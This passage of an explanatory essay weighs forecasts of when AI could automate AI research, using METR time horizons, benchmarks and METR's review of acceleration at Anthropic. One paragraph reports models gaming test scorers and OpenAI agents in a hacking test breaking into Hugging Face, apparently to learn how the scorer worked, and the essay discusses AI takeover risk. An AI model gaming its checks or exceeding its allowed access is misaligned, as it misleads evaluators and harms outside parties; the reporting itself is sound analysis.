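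Two years later she revised it to about 2040, and raised her chance of transformative AI by 2036 to 35 per cent. Part of the change came from her picturing a somewhat lower bar, at which automating AI research would be enough to bring on the rest. So by 2022 the shift from forecasting when machines could do everything to forecasting when they could do AI research was under way, and it made the dates earlier without any new laboratory result.

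In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent before the end of 2027. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the authors on the blog Astral Codex Ten, said that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. The other authors' medians ran from later in the 2020s to the early 2030s. The post suggested treating the scenario as 80th-percentile fast, meaning its author saw about a one-in-five chance of events moving that fast or faster.

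Most readers took the title as the prediction. When the group published a new model at the end of 2025, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported a delay of about three years, with autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. But Kokotajlo said his timelines had already been longer than 2027 when the scenario came out, and were now "a bit longer still", at around 2030. Part of the reported delay came from comparing the scenario's most likely year with the new model's median.

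The forecasts then began to move earlier. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. By August the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

| Forecast made | Event | Kokotajlo's date | Time still to go |
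|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Median 2028, most likely year 2027 | About 3 years |
| End of 2025 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 | About 4 years |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | Just over 2 years |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Median November 2027 | 15 months |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | Under 14 months |

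A forecaster who responds to evidence should sometimes move a date later and then earlier. But Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved by about two years in eight months, and a date fifteen months away is not precise if the same person can move it by more than that within a year. In the table, the forecast time remaining has shrunk much faster since the end of 2025 than the passage of time alone would explain, which doesn't fit the joke critics often make that human-level AI is always the same distance away.

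### Where the August dates came from

The group originally relied on time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete, as measured by the research group METR. But nobody knew what time horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. In August, Lifland and colleagues added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI.

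The simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the authors track the excess over 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19:

log<sub>2</sub>(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings; 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

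Counted from August 2026, this gives May 2028. That is half a year later than his final median, which also drew on the other methods and a fuller model.

Small changes in the inputs shift the forecast substantially. A METR study had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these numbers were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 delays the automated coder to about May 2029. An estimate derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, corrected for one unusually strong model, put the doubling time at about 3.5 months. Using that figure with Kokotajlo's other two brings the forecast forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to colleagues who felt that growth was slower.

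All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than three separate forecasts would be, because each method sets the same quantity, the computation needed for an automated coder, inside the same model, and the same three people chose the weights.

### The update of November 2026

In early November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and five co-authors published a response within days, declaring in its title that the intelligence explosion looked likely for 2027 "after all". They took METR's estimate to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. All six now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of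 one arriving before 2029 at 50 per cent. The six also put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI arriving before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

They reached these dates by extending several trends. Assuming that AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent rate gives July or September 2027, depending on how the calculation treats uncertainty. Extending a graph of how much of its research Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The group also went back to its full model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold figure. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, three months after the post. The median moved later when the group also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, because that meant slower growth between May and November than in a typical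 future from the first set.

February 2027 is the least reliable of these dates. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large acceleration by November. Either the model was wrong about how AI progress works or METR's estimate was too high. If the model was wrong, the few simulations that happened to match METR's estimate may be wrong about everything after it. If the estimate was too high, the filter selected the wrong simulations. The authors looked for the model's mistake but said they could not reach strong conclusions. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine their main findings.

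The simpler extrapolations do not have this problem, but they all rely heavily on evidence from one company, Anthropic, so a mistake about it would undermine their agreement. About a week later, OpenAI released richer data on its own research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), these data showed only a small increase in the rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's.

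### The claim that it could be months

The most alarming dates come from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026. In three lectures that November, speaking for himself, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years. He saw "meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months", but added that much of the risk lay further out. He treated any number as only an opinion, because there was no model or comparable past event to derive one from.

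He did give numbers for narrower questions. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises one of them as a 1 in 3 chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying there is "a reasonable chance" that within a year companies will produce systems much better than humans at almost everything. Both are forecasts of what AI could do. Neither means that he expects a takeover within a year, because that also depends on whether such an AI would try and whether anyone would stop it in time.

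His view that disaster could come within months is an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover. Mother Jones describes the consensus in that community as a few years, with the risks in the coming year worth taking seriously but far from inevitable. The magazine presented Christiano's warning alongside Kokotajlo's and one from Cotra, who now works at METR. Cotra, whose median forecast six years earlier was 2050, said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She also said the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. Cotra and Christiano are married, so their warnings may be less independent than they look.

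Other people who take the danger seriously gave later dates that month. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 per cent, "but not so far under", and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as expected rather than merely possible. He thought it was a realistic possibility, though unlikely, that humanity could lose control in 2027. Patel still held the view he had argued for a year and a half, that models' inability to learn on the job limits their usefulness. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) nevertheless defended his expectation of superintelligence by 2030. A month earlier, the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner had said it could come sooner, possibly in a year to 18 months, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. Turner also said that AI abilities were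 "spiky", already superhuman in much of mathematics but still poor at some kinds of common sense.

### Forecasters who expect more time

Ord, whose book did much to put AI at the top of the movement's list, is among those who expect progress to slow. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and computing power, he said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Mother Jones reports that critics of the intelligence explosion make a related argument that recent gains came alongside huge increases in money and computing power, and that those increases may not continue. If Ord is right, the trends that Lifland and his colleagues extended through 2027 would begin to slow that year. But if AI has begun to speed up AI research, that could make up for slower growth in computing power, which is why forecasters gave METR's estimate so much weight.

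In late July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, was that the "first general AI system" would arrive in October 2032. About 1,900 people had submitted forecasts. According to 80,000 Hours, the median had been 2031 in December 2024, so it moved later during nineteen months in which AI advanced very quickly. This may be partly because the definition requires a robot that can assemble a model car as well as a system that can hold a conversation and write programs. For "weakly general AI", which needs no robot, the median among about 1,800 forecasters was August 2028. Both figures predate METR's November estimate, as does the summit's figure of 2033.

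Erdil's position shows how much sceptics inside this debate concede. A 20 per cent chance before 2029, judged in late November 2026, is about 10 per cent a year. Patel had expected Erdil and Kokotajlo to debate, and was surprised by how much they agreed. Both thought the difference between 20 per cent and more than 50 per cent was not huge, and that either number was high enough to require a serious plan. That is hard to deny for someone who ranks causes by expected loss, but the difference matters much more to someone deciding whether to halt a whole industry next month.

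### The track record

*AI 2027* is the easiest of these forecasts to check because it gave dates for many intermediate developments. Its authors first estimated that real progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this figure mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Uplift matters more for the scenario's central claim, and the authors' own estimate of it was only 17 per cent of what they had predicted. The reply was that AI companies' revenue, which was 80 per cent of the prediction at the time of the grading, had since overtaken it.

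By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues put overall progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that speed, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would come three to ten months late. In November they argued that, if METR was right, the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. In the same month the technology writer Naam argued nearly the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using OpenAI's data on real work inside the company, he found that the length of task its systems could complete with 80 per cent success had grown much more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicts.

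Both claims could be true. AI might greatly speed up a company's research by doing many short tasks, yet remain unreliable at long ones. But *AI 2027* depends on AI eventually taking over long, messy projects, so Naam's evidence counts against its later chapters more than its early ones. Progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace is a good result for a forecast that its own authors called faster than they expected, but it doesn't show that the later chapters, in which superintelligence arrives, will come true at all.

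Some recent forecasts of AI progress were too slow. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 quite plausible. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains that when it did not come, he lowered his chance of fully automated AI research before 2028. In 2026 he revised his forecasts in the other direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of the year AIs would have even odds of completing software tasks that take people years or decades, provided the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. He expected AIs to be highly reliable only on much shorter tasks, which take people hours or days. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up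 progress in 2026 by only 1.15 to 1.3 times. If METR's estimate is right, that was too low, and so was nearly all of the range predicted by the AI Futures Project's August model.

Earlier forecasters mostly made the opposite mistake and expected AI too soon. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, quotes the economist Herbert Simon as predicting in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That same year, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec was confident that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. All three were among the best-informed people of their time, and each was wrong by at least fifteen years.

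The site collects only failures, so it cannot show how often such forecasts fail. In one of its entries, from 1958, Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become the world's chess champion within ten years. It eventually happened, which suggests that the early optimists were not simply foolish, but it took 39 years. An error of almost three decades today would move a forecast of 2027 into the 2050s. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have evidence that Simon lacked, because they can measure systems that already do some of the work they are forecasting. But they are also extending a trend to a level that no system has reached.

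Anthropic's forecast can be checked soon. The company predicted "powerful AI", which its chief executive Dario Amodei has described as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credited the company for making a prediction at all, but said a more precise one would be better and judged this one unlikely to come true. The November forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher can't be checked until the end of 2027, and a deliberate slowdown before then would leave them untested. Most of the others will take far longer to judge. Lifland's August forecast, for example, gave a one in ten chance that an automated coder would come after October 2070, so the lack of one in 2035 would not prove him wrong.

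## The evidence from measured growth in AI abilities

Most of the forecasts for 2027 extend a curve of past progress. The argument behind them has three premises:

1. AI systems' measured abilities have grown along a steady curve.
2. The curve will continue.
3. At some height on the curve, an AI system amounts to AGI or more.

Someone can accept that AI has improved steadily and still doubt that it will continue to improve, or that a high enough test score would amount to AGI. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, produces the best-known curve of AI progress, which tracks time horizons.

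### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has more than a hundred software tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, the average time of the successful attempts (a geometric mean) counts as the task's length. An AI model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. If *t* is that length and *h* is the model's time horizon, the curve has the form

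chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)<sup>β</sup>)

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent horizon.

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, based on how long they take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. The human times come from newcomers, so an employee who already knows the project might need far less than two hours for the same work.

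### How steady the growth has been

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for five leading models.

| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon grew about 1,400-fold from the first row to the last. That is roughly ten and a half doublings in a little over three years, or one every four months.

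The measured growth rate depends on the starting year. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The choice of tasks also affects the rate, since METR's earlier set had given 165 days for the period since 2023. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported a mistake whose correction cut recent horizons by up to 20 per cent, which is only about a third of one doubling.

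The estimated growth rate has held up better than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplied every horizon by the same number would not affect the growth rate, but one that grew with the length of the task would, and ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data to check whether stronger testers had taken the harder tasks.

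The pace of real progress may also change while the line on METR's chart stays straight. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Leading models took 21 months to get from 4 minutes to 40 and about a year to get from 40 minutes to almost six hours, so if Fithian is right, they made the harder gain in less time.

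The research organisation Epoch AI provides a check that doesn't depend on how long tasks take people. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. Epoch gives the leading score as 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). It puts recent growth at 14 or 15 points a year, nearly twice the rate before April 2024. Naam cites a rule of thumb that a five-point rise corresponds to one doubling of the horizon at 80 per cent success. Fifteen points a year would then mean three doublings, or one every four months, in line with METR's recent figures.

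Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new kind of model could raise the rate of progress once without raising it every year. The published index fits that pattern so far, though METR thinks progress in Anthropic's unreleased models has sped up again with AI's help.

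### From twelve hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours. To get there from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the horizon must double 3.8 times:

log<sub>2</sub>(167 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.8

The dates below are counted from February 2026. The last column repeats the calculation for an 80 per cent success rate. At that rate, the same model's horizon was only about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so the gap is about 7.2 doublings.

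| If the horizon doubles every | A month-long task at 50 per cent | A month-long task at 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 7 months | Spring 2028 | Spring 2030 |

In 2025 METR expected AI models to reach a one-month time horizon, at a 50 per cent success rate, between late 2028 and early 2031, as Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported. Even the slowest rate in the table now gives an earlier date, because the horizon has since doubled faster than once every seven months.

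The starting point is very uncertain. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. At four months per doubling, starting from the lower end puts the month-long task in October 2027, and starting from the upper end puts it in August 2026, which has already passed.

The interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a member of METR's staff, says that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The newer set has 31 such tasks, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the others would take. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. For the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, it reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, while *Over eight months of progress in two* extrapolated from other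 scores to estimate a horizon of 87 hours.

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. This counters the suspicion that growth had slowed beyond the range METR could previously measure, at least on tasks that a computer can grade.

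A model with a one-month horizon would have a 50% chance of finishing a self-contained software project that takes a capable newcomer a month, if the project has a clear test of success. It might still be unable to do an ordinary programmer's job for a month.

### Benchmarks and mathematical proofs

Scores on individual benchmarks have risen even more steeply. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in published software. TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* reported in January 2025 that the top score had risen from 4.4 per cent to about 72 per cent in a year. By February 2026 OpenAI considered the benchmark useless as a measure of coding ability. Its audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates their scores. The audit also covered 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59 per cent of these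 had tests that rejected correct answers, making scores too low.

FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. In October 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, put the leading score at about 25 per cent, up from 10 per cent at the start of the year. The best model scored about 5 per cent on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4 in September 2026 and then solved the last remaining problem. Between those two results, Epoch, which runs the benchmark, corrected many faulty problems and cut the tier from 50 problems to 43, but these changes can account for only a small part of the rise.

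Unsolved problems are a better test, because no model can have seen the answers. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In October it published 722 manuscripts by the same model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI said the others could contain errors. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI also helped settle a problem that had been open for 87 years.

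The blogger Scott Alexander counts Navier–Stokes as solved, but the claim of a proof comes from the company that built the model, and mathematicians can take months or years to check such an important proof. A proof in Lean is quicker to check, because people mainly need to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender argued in September that the summer's mathematical results were less novel than they looked. Their article, *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, came out before the October manuscripts, so their criticism doesn't cover those.

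Christiano named results in mathematics and computer science as one of his two main reasons for expecting faster progress. Even if every proof is correct, the mathematical results come from a field unusually well suited to today's training methods. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and a computer can often check answers in mathematics or code but can't as easily judge whether a research direction is good.

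### Whether the growth will continue

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that extends from animals to people to superintelligence. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn much about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied in an open letter that each generation of GPT has been better than the last at almost everything, and cited research in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in models' benchmark scores. He accepts that progress will level off eventually but sees no good reason to expect that to happen just below human ability.

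Alexander's reply is a fair answer to anyone who is sure that AI will stall soon, but it doesn't show that it won't. METR explains that the data can't show which will happen, because growth that eventually levels off looks exponential at first, and tiny differences in the early measurements imply very different ceilings. The reply also doesn't answer Pinker's point about experiments, since a cleverer scientist may still have to wait for the results.

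The limit on how fast spending can grow is a more definite reason to expect a slowdown. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Three more years of growth at that rate would bring the total to about $4 trillion a year, roughly Japan's annual output. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, says that Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessor. A jump in spending like that makes new abilities arrive sooner, but a company can't repeat it every few months.

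Developers have also moved a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, suggests that this helped to shorten the doubling time to about three and a half months, and outlines a scenario in which it returns to seven months by the end of the year. Once the share reaches 100 per cent, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow only if the total budget grows.

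But Bengio and colleagues say that the gains of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs, which suggests that better methods can make up for some of the missing money. Even if growth slowed to one doubling every seven months, AI would still be able to do month-long tasks in 2028. Growth would have to nearly stop to delay that by decades.

### Whether a high enough score would amount to AGI

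Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected in 2025 that people took METR's first chart, which covers software, as proof of AGI within five years. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other abilities, including self-driving and operating a computer, but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the weakest abilities have horizons a thousand times shorter than the strongest, and both double at the same rate, the weakest are ten doublings behind, or more than three years at four months per doubling.

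Work that succeeds only half the time is also of limited use. Between GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Opus 4.6 two months later, the 50 per cent horizon doubled from about 6 hours to 12, but the 80 per cent horizon only rose from 66 minutes to 70. If Opus 4.6's fitted curve held up to 99 per cent success, its horizon there would be about 20 seconds. METR doesn't have enough very short tasks to measure this, so the figure only illustrates how steeply the horizon falls as the required success rate rises.

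METR replies that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have followed very similar trends, so higher reliability should arrive later but improve at a similar rate. The 50 per cent success rate is also an average across tasks. On tasks near its own horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A user who can check the results could retry the inconsistent ones.

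Models also cheat by tricking a test's scorer instead of doing the task. METR searches its runs for cheating and human reviewers rescore the suspicious ones, but they can correct only the cheating they notice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked. Cheating makes scores a worse guide to how well models do useful work, but that is little comfort to people who worry about control, because breaking into a company takes considerable skill.

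The more serious problem is that tests are tidier than real work. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, described his daily use of models in December 2026. He thought that the newest leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and he mostly kept using an older model from Anthropic.

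On real tasks inside AI companies, Naam finds 80 per cent horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's data for faulty tools and ambiguous instructions. Estimates based on the Epoch index are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap is a lag of about 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which matters because a constant lag would only push back the forecast dates.

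OpenAI's own figures show faster progress at lower reliability. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on those that take four to eight. Agents are therefore improving at real work, but their success varies by type of task. They succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

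Outside the AI companies the effects are smaller still. Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who regard AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators to curves of AI ability. McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 per cent of large firms were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, while the share of firms seeing any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads.

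Part of the lag is probably ordinary delay, since firms need time to reorganise around a new tool. People who fear an intelligence explosion can also argue that it would begin inside a few AI companies, perhaps well before the average firm made any money from AI. But more code did not produce proportionately more finished software, and AI companies could have the same trouble. If their researchers have to wait for computing power or the results of experiments, faster coding will speed up their research much less than the curves suggest.

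## The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

If AI's abilities keep growing at the pace of the past three years, models should be able to complete month-long, easily checked software projects in 2027 or 2028. That steady trend supports forecasts that superintelligence is years away. For it to arrive within months, progress has to speed up. People usually expect this for the reason Good gave in 1965, that once machines do the research that improves machines, each improvement helps bring about the next. For decades this argument was purely theoretical, but in 2026 AI companies published figures on how much AI helps their own researchers, and METR examined one of those companies from the inside.

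### How the loop would work

AI improves partly because companies train it with more computing power and researchers find better methods, which get more out of the same chips. More chips require factories, which take years to build, but better methods are only software, so AI systems working inside a data centre might find them very quickly.

A simple model shows when this would become an intelligence explosion. In the model, "software quality" means the amount of useful AI work a company gets from a fixed number of chips. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The model accounts for this with a number, *r*, which is how many times software quality doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles.

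Now suppose that AI does all the research. For software quality to double, total research must grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>, so each doubling needs 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much new research as the one before. But the AI has also become twice as good, and does research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2<sup>1/*r*</sup> ÷ 2 = 2<sup>(1/*r*) − 1</sup>

times as long as the previous one. The last column of the table shows how long ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took six months.

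| *r* | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | About 27 years |
| 1 | As long as the last | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long as the last | About 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | About 20 months |

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below. The central estimate from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, is about 1.2, with a range of roughly 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and at the top it takes only 0.6 times as long. Researchers estimate *r* by comparing past improvements in algorithms with the growth of the effort behind them. The data are sparse, and *r* would presumably fall as software approached whatever limits it has. The estimates are therefore compatible with both an explosion and a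 slowdown in progress.

No company is close to letting AI do all its research, and the parts that people still do limit how fast the research can go. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast. A tool like that would raise the pace of progress once, and the pace would then stay at the new level. To show that an intelligence explosion has begun, someone would need evidence that the pace keeps rising because the models keep getting better.

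### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time employees worked inside Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied staff surveys, headcount, computing power and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. The team had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research gets harder as it goes on and AI progress depends heavily on computing power.

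Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Much of this progress shows up only in models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models that finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the public models could argue that Anthropic made one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace.

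Press accounts give different ranges for the estimate because METR published several, which measure different things. The range of 1.5 to 2.8 is the 95 per cent confidence interval for the benchmark trend under METR's main method. When METR varied the method, its results ran from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Taking all its evidence together, including some it could not publish, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

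METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's trend could be the better guide.

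METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Outsiders, who lacked the internal data METR could check, had suspected that it did. *Over eight months of progress in two*, for example, suggested that Mythos might have used an unusual amount of computing power for an Anthropic model, and that the jump might therefore be temporary.

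Ruling out training compute does not prove that AI is the cause, because a company can also speed up by hiring more people, running more experiments or having better ideas. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.7. That matches the figure Lifland and his co-authors used for their November forecasts.

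So far AI is mostly helping Anthropic's researchers rather than replacing them. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR understood that AI could not yet do major work on the most important parts of training a model without human help. But staff described "signs of life" that suggested to METR that AI might soon be able to.

### How far outsiders can trust the estimate

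Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR warned that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation and that its team still disagreed about it. It also said the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

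Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and could show other companies how to go faster. His argument is reasonable if the speed-up is real, but the redactions leave outsiders with no way to confirm that it is.

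One reason to take METR seriously is that its staff started out sceptical and most of those on the project changed their minds after seeing the data. Another is that Anthropic's public account was less dramatic than its private one. In August the company publicly acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of the private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before.

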